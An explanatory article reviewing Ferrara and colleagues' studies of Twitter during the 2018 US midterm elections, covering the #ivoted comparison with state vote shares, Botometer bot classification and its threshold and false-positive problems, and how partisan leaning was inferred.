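# Emilio Ferrara and colleagues on social media manipulation in the 2018 US midterm elections

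## The election, the research team and the tweets they collected

In early 2019 Ashok Deb, Luca Luceri, Adam Badawy and Emilio Ferrara released two studies of Twitter during the United States midterm elections of 6 November 2018. In *Perils and Challenges of Social Media and Election Manipulation Analysis*, Deb, Luceri and colleagues (2019) asked whether tweets could reveal voter fraud or voter suppression. In some states, tweets about voting did not match the votes cast, but they found so many possible ordinary explanations that they warned against inferring fraud or suppression from social media. In *Red Bots Do It Better*, Luceri, Deb and colleagues (2019) compared liberal and conservative social bots, which are accounts run mainly by software. The conservative bots were more central to the discussion and drew more engagement from human users.

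### The midterms and the worries after 2016

A midterm election falls in the middle of a president's four-year term. Voters choose the whole House of Representatives, whose members serve two years, and roughly a third of the Senate, whose members serve six. In 2018 that meant 435 House seats and 35 Senate seats. Practically every state therefore had a federal contest, which suits a study that compares states. Republicans, who had held both chambers, kept the Senate and lost the House. Bach (2018), in *Americans Turned Out to Vote in the Midterms*, put turnout at 49.2% of eligible voters, just under 116 million people, the highest rate for a midterm since 1914.

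Voter fraud means casting or counting votes illegally, for instance by voting twice. Voter suppression means keeping eligible people from voting, through obstacles at the polls or false information about how and when to vote. Accusations of both had circulated since the 2016 presidential election. Donald Trump claimed, without evidence, that millions of people had voted illegally that year, and set up a commission on election integrity that disbanded in January 2018 without having shown widespread fraud. There was also concern about foreign efforts to suppress votes. In February 2018 a grand jury indicted 13 Russians over a social media campaign to influence the 2016 debate, alleging that it had encouraged members of minority groups to stay at home on election day.

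Bots were also among these fears, though they predated 2016. Ferrara (2019), in *Bots, elections, and social media*, dates the first anecdotal reports of attempts to steer opinion on Twitter to the 2010 midterms, when bots feigned support for some candidates and smeared their opponents. After 2016, Congress put pressure on the social media companies, and they put more effort into finding and suspending fake accounts. Ferrara says the team studied the 2018 election to find out whether these countermeasures had worked or the bots had adapted to them.

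A tweet is a short public post on Twitter, now called X. A retweet shares another account's tweet with one's own followers, and a reply answers a tweet publicly. A hashtag is a word or phrase starting with # that groups tweets on one subject and makes them easy to search. Retweets matter most in these studies because they show whose messages other accounts chose to spread.

The term "social bot" describes who or what runs an account, whatever the account's purpose. Ferrara, Varol and colleagues (2014) stress in *The Rise of Social Bots* that many bots are benign and that others exist to persuade, smear or deceive. Because an outsider cannot observe who or what runs an account, the midterm studies in practice count an account as a bot if it scored above a chosen threshold on Botometer, a machine-learning tool that rates how closely a Twitter account resembles known bots.

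### The authors and their earlier work

Ferrara helped to build that tool, on which the midterm studies rely. Davis, Varol and colleagues (2016) describe it under its first name in *BotOrNot*. Ferrara is one of the paper's five authors. The other four were at Indiana University, where Ferrara had also worked before moving to the Information Sciences Institute of the University of Southern California (USC). The tool had been open to the public since May 2014 and had answered more than a million requests by the time of the paper. It is fairly common in the field for researchers to use a tool they helped to build, but Ferrara's role is relevant because much of the later criticism concerns the tool.

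Deb and Badawy worked at the same institute. Badawy, Ferrara and their colleague Kristina Lerman had studied Russian influence accounts on Twitter and which users spread those accounts' messages. Deb and Luceri contributed equally to the paper on partisan bots. Luceri, who came from the University of Applied Sciences and Arts of Southern Switzerland and the University of Bern, later continued to work on the subject. In *Down the bot hole*, Luceri, Cardoso and Giordano (2020) followed bots on Twitter through the whole year before the midterms and found that hyperactive ones were prominent in spreading conspiracy stories.

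Ferrara and colleagues modelled the 2018 work on a study of the previous presidential race, *Social bots distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential election online discussion* (Bessi and Ferrara, 2016). Bessi and Ferrara collected 20.7 million tweets from nearly 2.8 million accounts between 16 September and 21 October 2016, using 23 search terms, most of them tied to a candidate or a debate. Twitter's query limits made it impractical to score every account, so they scored the 50,000 most active. Their bot-detection tool labelled 7,183 of these, a little under 15%, as likely bots. Applying that share to all the accounts, they estimated that about 400,000 bots had posted nearly a fifth of the tweets.

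The last step is the weak one because it assumes that an account with two election tweets is as likely to be a bot as an account with two thousand. Using data from the midterms, Yang, Hui and Menczer (2020), in *How Twitter Data Sampling Biases U.S. Voter Behavior Characterizations*, drew one sample of accounts at random and another in proportion to how much each account tweeted, and found that the heavy tweeters looked more like bots. The figure of 400,000 is therefore probably too high even if the tool was right about the accounts it scored. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, deny that the scores are right in any research of this kind.

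Even so, USC (2016) announced that bots had produced a fifth of all political tweets and were "swaying the discourse". Bessi and Ferrara had measured how much the supposed bots posted, in what tone, and how often others passed the posts on. Their data could not show whether anybody changed an opinion or a vote, and the same is true of the data in the two midterm papers.

### The tweets about having voted

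To study fraud and suppression, the team needed tweets that were related to actual votes. People used #ivoted, a hashtag that Twitter and Instagram promoted on election day, to tell their followers that they had voted. Deb and colleagues collected 249,106 tweets with this hashtag from 6 November. They reasoned that if people in every state posted it at about the same rate, a state's share of these tweets should be close to its share of the votes.

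Such a comparison fails if Twitter delivered only some of the tweets, and the missing ones may not be random. Morstatter and Pfeffer (2013), in *Is the Sample Good Enough?*, had complained that Twitter's Streaming API, the free feed most academics used to receive tweets as people posted them, came with little documentation of what it delivered and how much. Deb and colleagues therefore checked whether their #ivoted set was complete and judged that it contained nearly all the relevant tweets.

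Other researchers' findings about the feed make that judgement plausible. Yang, Hui and Menczer (2019), in *Bot Electioneering Volume*, explain that the free feed returned every tweet matching a search unless the matches exceeded 1% of Twitter's total traffic. Their own midterm collection took up 0.3 to 0.5% of the traffic, or roughly 700,000 tweets a day going by the totals they published a year later. Those figures put the limit well above a million tweets a day, so a quarter of a million #ivoted tweets would fit under it, though a burst on election evening might still have hit the limit for a while.

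The collection is complete only for the hashtag, not for voters. About 116 million people voted, so the 249,106 tweets come to about one for every 465 voters, and some of the accounts that used the hashtag will not have belonged to voters. Yang and colleagues, who later borrowed the method, did not accept the hashtag alone as proof of voting. They went through 13,084 #ivoted tweets with pictures and kept the 8,092 accounts whose picture showed that a real person had just voted, usually someone wearing an "I Voted" sticker. Compared with these, the accounts that had posted #ivoted without a picture included more right-leaning ones and behaved somewhat more like bots.

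### The general election tweets

The second and much larger set covers the wider conversation. Luceri and colleagues collected it through the Streaming API from 6 October to 19 November 2018, a month before the election and two weeks after it, because several races were still undecided when the polls closed. (The paper speaks of 42 days, although the dates span 45.) The filter consisted of five keywords:

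- 2018midtermelections
- 2018midterms
- elections
- midterm
- midtermelections

This brought in 2.7 million tweets. The team removed duplicates, which can arise when a program sends the same query twice, and then dropped everything that was not in English. The data contained 59 languages, but Spanish, the next most common after English, had only 3,177 tweets. That small number reflects the English keywords more than how much Spanish-speaking Americans tweeted about the election, since they would have written "elecciones".

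The remaining problem was English tweets on other subjects, since "elections" could refer to any country and "midterm" could mean an exam. The team removed tweets about elections in Cameroon and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, independence for Biafra, democracy in Kenya and the main Indian parties, as well as tweets from college students complaining about or studying for their midterms. This may have missed some unrelated tweets. Brazil elected a president in October 2018 and Afghanistan elected a parliament, and neither country is on the paper's list, though the list may only give examples.

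After cleaning, just under 2.6 million tweets from 997,406 accounts remained, an average of fewer than three per account. Of these, 452,288 were original tweets, 267,973 were replies and 1,869,313 (72%) were retweets. Because retweets make up most of the data, the analysis of bots relies heavily on who retweeted whom. Luceri and colleagues published the tweets' identification numbers so that others could retrieve the same tweets.

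Deb and colleagues also took a third set of 82,046 tweets from this material, using the same keywords but keeping only tweets from election day. It serves as a baseline for the #ivoted tweets. Heavy Twitter use in a state may explain why it stands out in both sets, but not why it stands out only for #ivoted.

### What five keywords miss

On election day, one hashtag yielded three times as many tweets as all five general keywords together, which suggests that the keywords missed a lot. Someone who wrote "Vote for Beto" or argued about a Senate race in Arizona would appear in the general set only if they also used one of the five terms. According to Twitter's published rules, the filter also matched whole words, so "elections" would not have found "election", and "midterm" would not have found "midterms".

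Yang and colleagues instead started from a few well-known hashtags, such as #maga, the Trump slogan, and #bluewave, its Democratic counterpart. They then added others that often appeared with them, and a tag for each state's Senate race. The 143 hashtags in their later study produced about 60 million tweets from 3.5 million accounts between 5 October and the end of the year, roughly twelve times as many tweets a day as the five keywords found. Other archives are also larger than the five-keyword collection. Documenting the Now (2019), a catalogue of tweet collections, lists one on the 2018 congressional election with 171 million tweets, gathered over almost a year. The *U.S. Midterm Election Twitter Dataset 2018*, which covers only tweets by, to or mentioning House candidates, has 1.7 million tweets and 6.5 million retweets from seven weeks.

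The general set averages fewer than 60,000 tweets a day, far below the free feed's ceiling, so the gap is very likely due to the choice of search terms rather than Twitter withholding tweets. Generic terms have the advantage of favouring neither party, whereas a list built out from slogans depends on the slogans it starts with. But generic terms select for news headlines and people who talk about "the midterms" as an event, and they probably under-represent the partisan cheering and local arguments where one might expect political bots to be most active. It is impossible to tell from these data which way that shifts a comparison of liberal and conservative bots.

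A longer list would not have solved every problem. In the large hashtag collection, Yang and colleagues found that accounts sampled in proportion to their tweets were markedly more conservative than accounts sampled at random. Over 65% of the accounts sampled in proportion to their tweets had posted more than a hundred political tweets, compared with 12% or less in the other groups. Any figure based on counting tweets gives most of the weight to these few prolific accounts. The midterm papers use such figures as well as counts of accounts, which do not have this problem.

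### The outside yardsticks

The team used two sources from outside Twitter as checks. For votes, it used state turnout figures from the United States Elections Project, run by Michael McDonald of the University of Florida. *America Goes to the Polls 2018* describes the project as the official source of national and state turnout rates. McDonald republished the figures in 2024 as *2018 General Election Turnout Rates (v1.1)*.

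Ferrara and colleagues used Gallup's *State Party Affiliation, 2017* for data on party allegiance, which they could compare with their own division of accounts into liberal and conservative. Gallup had asked 180,106 adults which party they identified with or leaned towards; 45% chose the Democrats and 38% the Republicans. The telephone interviews took place in 2017, so the data were about a year old when people voted. Their precision also varies by state. California had 18,168 respondents and Wyoming 493, and Gallup gives a margin of error of three percentage points for most states and up to six for the rest.

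## How accounts were labelled as bot or human, liberal or conservative

Both midterm papers classify accounts as bot or human with Botometer, and as liberal or conservative by the news they shared and whom they retweeted. An error in either classification therefore affects the comparisons of states and of partisan bots.

### From an account to a bot score

Botometer's makers trained it on accounts already labelled as bot or human, and it found combinations of characteristics that separate the two. Yang, Varol and colleagues (2019) describe version 3, which the midterm team used, in *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots*. They list 57,155 bots and 30,853 humans as training data, including spam accounts, celebrities and fake followers that the Indiana group had bought. They also acknowledge that researchers have no agreed working definition of a social bot.

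To score an account, Botometer fetches its 200 most recent tweets, along with other people's tweets that mention it, and computes about 1,200 features in six groups:

- the profile, such as the account's age and whether it still has the default picture
- the account's friends on Twitter
- the network of retweets and mentions around it
- the timing of its tweets
- content and language, such as the number of nouns and verbs
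- sentiment, meaning the emotional tone of the tweets

The makers added features to version 3 that might expose information operations. One example is a mismatch in time zones, as when a profile is set to US Eastern time but most of its followers are on Moscow time.

The classifier is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that each classify an account as bot or human using some of the features. The raw score is the share of trees that classify the account as a bot, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean a 70% chance that the account is a bot, although many users read it that way.

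### The threshold of 0.3

Most raw scores fell near the middle of the scale, which made Botometer's results look inconclusive for nearly every account. In version 3, its developers stretched the scale with a statistical correction so that a score could be read as the likelihood that an account was a bot. The correction changes the scores but keeps accounts in the same order.

Earlier studies, including the one on the 2016 election, had counted accounts scoring above 0.5 as bots. Luceri and colleagues give two reasons for lowering the threshold to 0.3. They infer from a graph by Yang and colleagues that 0.3 on the new scale is as sensitive as 0.5 on the old one, and they say that bots had become more sophisticated.

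The first reason helps with comparisons to older work, though only roughly, because version 3 also had new features and new training data. It doesn't show that 0.5 on the old scale was a good threshold. Yang and colleagues note that the natural threshold for a well-calibrated classifier is 0.5. As for the second reason, a lower threshold catches more disguised bots but also mislabels more humans as bots.

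A threshold of 0.3 is low. The makers calibrated the scores on roughly equal numbers of bots and humans. If the calibration is right, an account that scores 0.3 resembles the humans in the training data more than twice as much as the bots (0.7 to 0.3). Labelling it a bot reduces total errors only if at least 70% of all accounts are bots. The makers estimate that 15% of Twitter accounts are bots, in which case a threshold near 0.85 would minimise total errors. Someone who considers missing a bot far worse than mislabelling a human could still defend 0.3, but neither midterm paper makes that argument. Version 3 also offered a "complete automation probability", which takes the 15% estimate into account. Yang and colleagues warn that anyone who ignores how rare bots are will count too many.

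With the threshold at 0.3, Luceri and colleagues labelled 21.1% of the accounts as bots, and these had posted 30.6% of the tweets. Most accounts scored below 0.2, but the distribution has some peaks around 0.3, so a small shift in the threshold could relabel many accounts.

### Accounts without a score

Botometer returned no score for 35,029 accounts, or 3.5%. The team looked them up and found that Twitter had suspended 99.4% of them and that the remaining users had made their tweets private. Deb and colleagues knew the US state of 1,033 such accounts, and counted the 1,019 suspended ones as bots and the 14 private ones as humans. This choice can hardly have mattered, because they had almost 300,000 accounts in total.

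Ferrara takes the suspensions as evidence that these accounts were bots too. This evidence is weak, because Twitter also suspended people for things like harassment. The suspensions also don't test Botometer's labels, since Botometer never scored these accounts.

The later study of the whole year before the midterms allows a better check. Luceri and colleagues found 943,126 of the same accounts there, 184,545 of them labelled as bots. By October 2020 Twitter had suspended 38,164 of the 943,126 accounts, and another 30,688 no longer existed. Even if every one of these had been a labelled bot, more than 60% of the labelled bots would still have been online two years after the election. Either Twitter missed them or many were never bots. (The set probably lacks accounts that Twitter suspended before December 2019, because the researchers could only retrieve tweets that were still available then.)

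### Tests on known accounts

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested version 3 within months of the midterm analysis. They used 4,134 accounts:

- 1,018 accounts of American and German national politicians
- 955 obvious bots, most of which openly said they were bots
- 2,161 accounts that Botometer's makers had labelled by hand, and on which they had partly trained the tool

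A script requested the scores every day from 3 March to 2 June 2019.

Their first measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen bot scores higher than a randomly chosen human. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect tool would give 1. Botometer reached 0.85 on all the accounts together, 0.93 at telling American politicians from bots, and 0.76 to 0.77 on the German sets. The American figure is closer to the midterm case but may overstate Botometer's accuracy. Gallwitz and Kreil report that Botometer labelled 47% of the members of Congress on Twitter as bots in April 2018, just before version 3 came out, and only 0.4% in May 2019. They suspect that Botometer's developers had added these politicians to the training data.

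Unlike the AUC, precision (the share of flagged accounts that really are bots) depends on how common bots are. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser therefore resampled their accounts so that 15% were bots, and applied a threshold of 0.76 from an earlier German study. Only 59% of the flagged accounts were bots, and the tool missed about 80% of the bots. With a threshold of 0.3 it would have missed fewer, but precision would very likely have been even lower.

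The scores also changed over time. Over the three months, 27.2% of the new set of declared bots scored above 0.76 on at least one day and below it on another, compared with 0.6% of the American politicians. This matters for the midterm papers because the team scored the accounts in early 2019, when a busy account's 200 most recent tweets would have dated from after the election.

### How rare bots distort the count

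An invented example shows what these errors can do to the figure of 21.1%. Suppose that Botometer, at the team's threshold, catches 80% of bots and wrongly flags 15% of humans. These rates are purely illustrative, as the midterm papers give none. If *p* is the true share of bots, then

0.80 × *p* + 0.15 × (1 − *p*) = 0.211

and *p* comes to about 9%. Out of 1,000 accounts, 94 are bots and the tool flags 75 of them. The other 906 are humans and it flags 136 of those. That makes 211 flagged accounts, of which only about 36% are bots.

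The result depends mostly on the false positive rate. If the tool wrongly flags 5% of humans instead of 15%, the true share of bots is about 21%, and roughly four in five flagged accounts are bots. If it wrongly flags 21.1%, the data could contain no bots.

The known rates at which Botometer mistakes people for bots vary widely. In May 2019 Gallwitz and Kreil found that it misclassified 12% of Nobel laureates, 17.7% of Reuters journalists and 35.9% of the staff of the German news agency dpa. These people may not use Twitter as most voters do. Gallwitz and Kreil also cite researchers who hand-checked 500 random accounts from a debate about face masks and found no bots, although Botometer had flagged 29 of the accounts (5.8%). So 15% is a plausible rate for the midterm accounts, but a much lower one is also possible.

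### Does the threshold assume the answer?

Gallwitz and Kreil's more basic objection is that researchers can't sensibly decide whether an ambiguous account is a bot without knowing how common bots are. Choosing a threshold amounts to assuming how common they are, so the number of accounts flagged depends on that assumption. A researcher who expects many bots will pick a low threshold and find many.

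The objection is right about studies that count flagged accounts and stop there, as the midterm papers largely do.

Researchers can avoid this circularity by checking a random sample of accounts by hand, measuring the two error rates and solving the equation above for the true share.

Gallwitz and Kreil checked accounts by hand in two other datasets. The first consisted of followers of German parties with scores above 0.76. They inspected 109 and found no bots, and more than a fifth of these accounts had posted only one tweet. The second consisted of almost 198,000 accounts flagged at a threshold of 0.5 in a study of tweets about vaccines. Of the 121 they could inspect, 116 showed no sign of automation and five were harmless accounts that were automated or partly automated. This second dataset is more like the midterm data, because every account in it had tweeted one of the keywords.

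However, neither sample contains midterm accounts, and Gallwitz and Kreil only count an account as a social bot if it poses as a human to manipulate opinion. A manual check can also miss a bot that imitates people well. Still, 116 of the 121 accounts in one set look like ordinary users, and many of them would have to be very good imitations for the set's bot labels to be mostly right.

### The defence, and what higher thresholds do

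In *Botometer 101*, Yang, Ferrara and Menczer (2022) reply that some critics, whom they don't name, pick small sets of accounts with high error rates and then dismiss the whole field. The charge doesn't fit the two samples above very well. Gallwitz and Kreil did choose which studies to examine, but they took every 2,500th flagged account from one list and every 1,500th from the other.

*Botometer 101* gives advice close to what the critics want. It recommends that researchers ideally label some of their own accounts by hand and choose the threshold that works best on them. If they can't, they should repeat the analysis at several thresholds. *Social Bots* (2023), a later chapter by Botometer's makers, also describes the best solution as hand-labelling accounts from the discussion under study.

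Ferrara writes that the results "remain substantially unchanged" at a higher bot-score threshold and that manual checks showed the labels were of reasonable quality. He doesn't say which threshold, how many accounts the team checked or how many labels were wrong. He is presumably referring to the comparisons between groups, because a higher threshold would lower the 21.1% share of accounts labelled as bots.

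When bot counts are wrong, comparisons based on them may be wrong too. *Botometer 101* gives an example, comparing tweets about two cryptocurrencies with tweets about Apple shares. At a threshold of 0.5, likely bots posted a larger share of the cryptocurrency tweets than of the Apple tweets. At 0.7 the order reversed, because the cryptocurrency accounts clustered around 0.6 while more of the Apple accounts scored close to 1. Liberal and conservative accounts could differ in the same way, so the missing figures matter.

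Recent work also suggests that findings about bots depend on the threshold used to label them. Bal and Pacheco (2025), in *Echoes of Automation*, analysed more than 315 million tweets about Brazilian politics with a faster version of Botometer, at thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. At the two lower thresholds, the bots' tone was steadier than the humans', but at 0.9 it swung more sharply. At 0.9, replies also rose from about 25% to nearly 80% of the bots' tweets after the 2018 election.

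The midterm analysis is now hard to repeat. After Twitter restricted access to its data in 2023, Botometer could no longer score accounts on request. Its successor, Botometer X, relies on scores calculated from data collected before June 2023, according to the maintainers' June 2024 notice on the *botometer* software page. Users can get new scores if they supply the data themselves, according to Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api* entry. Archivarix's *X API v2 (official)* page lists a price of $0.005 per post since early 2026. At that rate, 200 tweets from each of the 997,406 midterm accounts would cost about a million dollars, and they would be today's tweets rather than those of 2018.

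### Liberal or conservative

Luceri and colleagues inferred political leaning from links to news sites. Using ratings from AllSides and Media Bias/Fact Check, they listed 641 liberal and 398 conservative outlets, including moderately partisan ones on each side. Most links on Twitter are shortened, which hides their destination. The team expanded only the 5,000 most popular links, which made up more than a third of all those shared, and found 32,115 tweets linking to liberal outlets and 25,273 linking to conservative ones.

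The team labelled an account liberal if it had shared more liberal than conservative links, labelled it conservative if the reverse was true, and dropped ties. This produced 38,920 seed accounts, which averaged at most about one and a half partisan links each, so many of the labels must rest on a single link. Someone who shares an article to mock it gets the same label as someone who agrees with it.

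For the other accounts, the team used label propagation. It built a network that linked two accounts if one had retweeted the other, then spread the seeds' labels through it. In the usual form of this method, an unlabelled account takes the most common label among its neighbours, and the process repeats until the labels stop changing. The team could assign a leaning to 63% of the bots and 67% of the humans. The seeds make up about 6% of the accounts with a leaning, so the team inferred nearly all the political labels from retweets.

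To test the method, the team hid the labels of a fifth of the seeds, predicted them from the rest, and repeated this until it had predicted the label of every seed. Precision and recall were both around 0.89. Precision is the share of accounts given a label that really had it, and recall is the share of accounts with a given label for which the method recovered that label.

That is a good result for accounts that share partisan news, but it is much weaker evidence about the other 94%. People who post partisan links are probably more political than average and retweet more within their own camp, which makes them easy to classify. An account whose only connection is one retweet of a popular post gets its label from that retweet. The test also assumes the link rule is correct, so it can't measure how accurately the rule identifies people's politics.

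### The comparison with Gallup

Deb and colleagues had an outside check on their political labels. They labelled 73% of the accounts with a leaning as liberal and 27% as conservative, while Gallup's figures were 45% Democratic and 38% Republican. The rest of Gallup's sample leaned to neither party. Excluding them gives a split of about 54 to 46, which is a fairer comparison but still far from 73 to 27.

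Gallup put Alabama at 35% Democratic and 50% Republican, a Republican lead of 15 points. The team labelled 42% of the state's Twitter accounts liberal and 31% conservative, a liberal lead of 11 points and a difference of 26 points from Gallup. The Twitter accounts leaned further left than Gallup's figures in every state, by a few points in some and by more than 60 in others.

Part of the difference may be real, if liberals were more likely to use Twitter or to tweet about the midterms, and part may come from the method. Rating organisations tend to place several large general news outlets left of centre, so the method could label a person liberal for only sharing election results from one of them, and do the same to people who retweeted that person. Party also differs from ideology. Gallup would count a conservative Democrat in Alabama as a Democrat, while the Twitter method might label the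 same person conservative. Deb and colleagues suspected that their data over-represented left-leaning users, but could not determine whether the cause was the inference method, the population on Twitter or something else.

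## Comparing #ivoted tweets with votes cast to look for fraud or suppression

Deb and colleagues expected each state's share of the #ivoted tweets to be close to its share of the votes. If a state's share of the tweets is much larger than its share of the votes, and few other states show such a gap, some ballots cast there may not have been counted. If its share of the tweets is smaller, the count could in principle include ballots that no real voter cast.

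### Placing users in states

Fewer than 1% of the tweets carried geographic coordinates, so the team used the location line in each user's profile, which is free text of up to 100 characters. A program searched it for capitalised two-letter state codes such as TX, and then for full state names. The study excluded Washington, D.C., so the program had to avoid counting its residents as living in Washington state. If a user's profile had named several states over time, the team used the most common one. When one user changed "New York, NY" to "Vote Blue!", the team kept New York.

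This identified a state for 44.7% of the #ivoted authors and about 30% of those in the general set. The rule misses people who wrote only "Houston" or "Chicago" but includes those who wrote only "New York", because the city and the state share a name. That could inflate New York's numbers in every data set, and the paper doesn't test for it.

### The calculation

For each state *i*, the team calculated a state tweet rate (STR), a state vote rate (SVR) and the difference between them:

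STR(*i*) = tweets from state *i* ÷ tweets from all 50 states

SVR(*i*) = votes from state *i* ÷ votes from all 50 states

δ(*i*) = STR(*i*) − SVR(*i*)

A positive δ means that the state had a larger share of the tweets than of the votes. To decide which differences were unusual, the team divided each one by the standard deviation of all 50, a measure of how widely they spread around their average, δ̄:

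s(*i*) = δ(*i*) ÷ √( Σ (δ(*j*) − δ̄)² ÷ 50 ), where the sum runs over all states *j*

This is the standard formula. The paper's version omits the square, which must be a misprint, because the unsquared deviations always add up to zero and the formula would then divide by zero. The team selected for inspection any state with a score of at least 2 or at most −2.

The formulas count tweets, but the results mostly list numbers of authors, so it is unclear whether someone who posted #ivoted five times counts once or five times.

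### New York, California and Texas

After the team removed 15,856 accounts labelled as bots, 62,306 #ivoted authors with a known state remained. Three states had far more tweets than expected from the number of votes cast, and the other 47 were within two standard deviations. The table gives those three states' scores in each version of the analysis that excluded bots.

| Tweets | New York | California | Texas |
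|---|---|---|---|
| #ivoted | 5.8 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| #ivoted without retweets | 6.3 | not given | 0.4 |
| General keywords, election day | 5.6 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| General keywords, whole period | 4.7 | 2.8 | 3.1 |

Deb and colleagues wrote that if there had been voter suppression, these three states would be the places to look for it, based on the first row. Texas no longer stands out in the second row, which excludes retweets. They made up 62.2% of the #ivoted activity there. There is a good case for excluding them, since someone who retweets another person's #ivoted post doesn't clearly say that they voted themselves.

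The same states lead in the two sets of general midterm tweets, which serve as the baseline. (The paper counts California as an anomaly in both sets, though California's election-day score of 1.6 is below the paper's threshold.) Lost ballots wouldn't explain why New Yorkers also tweeted so much about the midterms. Heavier Twitter use, or the way the team assigned states, could explain both those tweets and the state's high #ivoted count.

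Keeping the bots in the data changed little. Deb and colleagues suggest that this was because bots and humans used many of the same hashtags, but a simpler explanation is that removing about a fifth of every state's accounts barely changes the states' shares. Only 16.0% of New York's #ivoted accounts were labeled as bots, against an average of 21.0%, so removing bots slightly increased its share. Botometer's errors therefore matter much less here than they do for counts of bots.

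### Reading the tweets by hand

Because New York stood out most, the team read all the tweets from there and found no red flags. One user wrote on election day that they had just learned they were a victim of voter fraud, but nothing showed whether this was true or what came of it. Another user complained that they couldn't reach the voting booth without photo identification. One person replied asking for details, and another gave the number of an election hotline. The paper discusses this thread under New York but gives Florida in the picture's caption.

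Other tweets the team noted were also anecdotes. One family's first-time voter couldn't vote after registering on a motor vehicle department's website without realising that the process wasn't automatic. Another user alleged fraud in Ohio, and many people retweeted a claim of "massive voter fraud" in several states. One tweet about broken voting machines did match a report in the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* that some voters left and many distrusted the paper ballots offered instead. That newspaper covers Georgia, one of the 47 states that looked normal.

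The authors saw no sign that people who complained on Twitter also complained to the Department of Justice. They recommended that the department be present on social media before and during elections to engage with people who might have trouble voting. In *Observing Election Incidents in the United States via Twitter*, Mebane, Wu and colleagues (2018) note that official complaints under the Help America Vote Act, a federal law of 2002, must be notarised, and that very few people file them.

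### The authors' own warnings

Deb and colleagues found no evidence of fraud or suppression beyond anecdotes, and concluded that a superficial reading of the anomalies could easily mislead. They needed a representative sample of real voters with known locations and political leanings, but their Twitter users leaned further left than Gallup's respondents and mostly had no known state. They couldn't correct for these biases. The popularity of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who was running for the House in New York, and Beto O'Rourke, who was running for the Senate in Texas, may also have led to extra tweets in those states, both of which were outliers. Some accounts labelled as human may have belonged to companies or other organisations.

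Their other main concern was what statisticians call the garden of forking paths. An analyst makes many choices, such as how to clean the data or where to set a threshold. Each may be reasonable, but different choices could have given a different result. The paper's example is Texas, which is an outlier when the analysis includes retweets but not when it excludes them. Someone who had run only the analysis with retweets could have reported Texas as suspicious in good faith.

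Even so, the authors thought that the approach had looked promising, because tweets and votes agreed closely in 47 of 50 states.

### Does the agreement in 47 states mean much?

The paper doesn't include the following check of its measure, but the check requires only the paper's formula and published turnout figures. The check suggests that the agreement is little evidence of how well the method works.

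Populous states have more voters and more Twitter users, so a state's share of the tweets on almost any subject will resemble its share of the votes. The test also guarantees that tweets and votes will appear to agree in at least 38 of the 50 states, whatever the data. Both sets of shares add up to 100%, so the average difference is exactly zero and the squares of the 50 scores always add up to 50. A state with a score of 2 or more, in either direction, adds at least 4 to that total, so there can be at most 12 such states.

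New York's score of 5.8 contributes 33.6 of the 50, and California and Texas bring the total to about 43, which leaves room for at most one more outlier. New York's excess made the standard deviation so large that a substantial problem in another state could have gone unnoticed.

The measure also favours large states, because it uses differences between raw shares. A small state with 0.2% of the votes and 0.4% of the tweets has twice as many tweets as expected, but a difference of only 0.2 percentage points. A large state with 10% of the votes and 12% of the tweets has a difference of 2 points and scores ten times as high, even though its tweets exceed expectations by only a fifth. Dividing the share of tweets by the share of votes would have shown that the small state was further from what was expected. Chance couldn't easily explain the small state's result, either, since 0.2% of the users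 in the #ivoted data is about 125 people, and random variation would rarely add more than 25 or so.

Mebane and colleagues found that California, Texas, Florida and New York had the most tweets about voting experiences in the 2016 election. Per resident, however, the District of Columbia had the most, followed by Nevada and North Carolina.

Turnout may also explain part of the gap. It was 42.1% in New York and 46.3% in Texas, compared with 50.3% nationally, according to a map by the Minnesota Secretary of State (2018) that uses figures from the same source as the paper. People who don't vote can still tweet about an election, so if eligible voters tweeted at the same rate everywhere, New York's share of the general tweets would exceed its share of the votes by almost a fifth, and Texas's by about 9%. California's turnout was 49.3%, close to the national figure, so its gap needs another explanation.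 Hawaii (39.3%) and Mississippi (40.7%) had even lower turnout than New York, but neither was an outlier, as one would expect from a measure that favours large states.

The vote totals were also provisional. The paper used an 18 November estimate of 116.2 million votes, whereas *America Goes to the Polls 2018* gives a final count of 118,532,829. The difference is 2%, though it would matter if most of the extra votes came from one large state.

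### Who posts #ivoted, and who doesn't

Even with a better formula, the comparison could miss suppression that stops people from voting. People whom poll workers turn away, or who stay home because of a false message about the election date, haven't voted and have no reason to post #ivoted. Such suppression lowers both the tweets and the votes, so it may leave no gap between them. A surplus of #ivoted tweets would fit a narrower problem, in which people cast ballots that officials then lost or rejected.

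This comparison would detect only very large-scale fraud. Ten thousand illegal votes would change a state's share of the national vote by less than 0.01 percentage points, yet the margin in Florida's 2018 Senate race was about that many votes.

The #ivoted set is also biased because it covers only 6 November, while many Americans vote early or by post. In 2016, Mebane and colleagues found more tweets about voting in the five weeks before election day than on the day itself, although election day was the busiest single day. New York had no early voting in 2018, so nearly everyone there voted on the day the hashtag was popular. This could explain some of New York's #ivoted surplus, but not its high score in the tweets from the whole period.

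Yang and colleagues compared #ivoted accounts without pictures to photographed voters and found further reasons not to treat everyone who posts #ivoted as a voter. More of the accounts without pictures had become inaccessible by 5 January 2019, usually because Twitter had suspended them. A larger share of them also tweeted mainly through Twitter's website and a smaller share from an iPhone, a pattern other researchers had found among trolls.

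The heavy tweeters in the same study, whom the researchers had sampled in proportion to their tweets, differed far more. Over 70% had shared at least one link to a source the researchers classed as low in credibility. They were also the most likely to have deleted more than 100 tweets at once, which can hide past activity. If the state comparison counted tweets rather than people, such accounts could have influenced it heavily. Sampling accounts at random removed most of the distortion, although the randomly sampled group had the highest rate of inaccessible accounts.

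Checking photographs is a reasonable way to filter out false claims of having voted. One researcher took about 30 hours to check them all. An automated version, which looked for the letters "vot" in each picture, took under 15 minutes and cost about $20. Of the pictures it accepted, 81% showed a voter, but it found only 59% of all the pictures that showed one. Neither version solves the geographical problem, since a genuine voter in New York still counts towards New York's surplus. Both also miss voters who prefer not to announce it, and people who tried to vote but failed.

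### Looking for the problems themselves

Other researchers have looked directly for people who describe trouble at the polls, which is a better way to look for fraud or suppression. Mebane and colleagues trained a classifier on tweets they had labelled by hand, and used it to find 315,180 distinct texts about voting experiences in the weeks up to and including election day in 2016. These experiences included long queues and registration problems, but also successful voting. The classifier's precision and recall were both close to 0.9 on tweets with location data.

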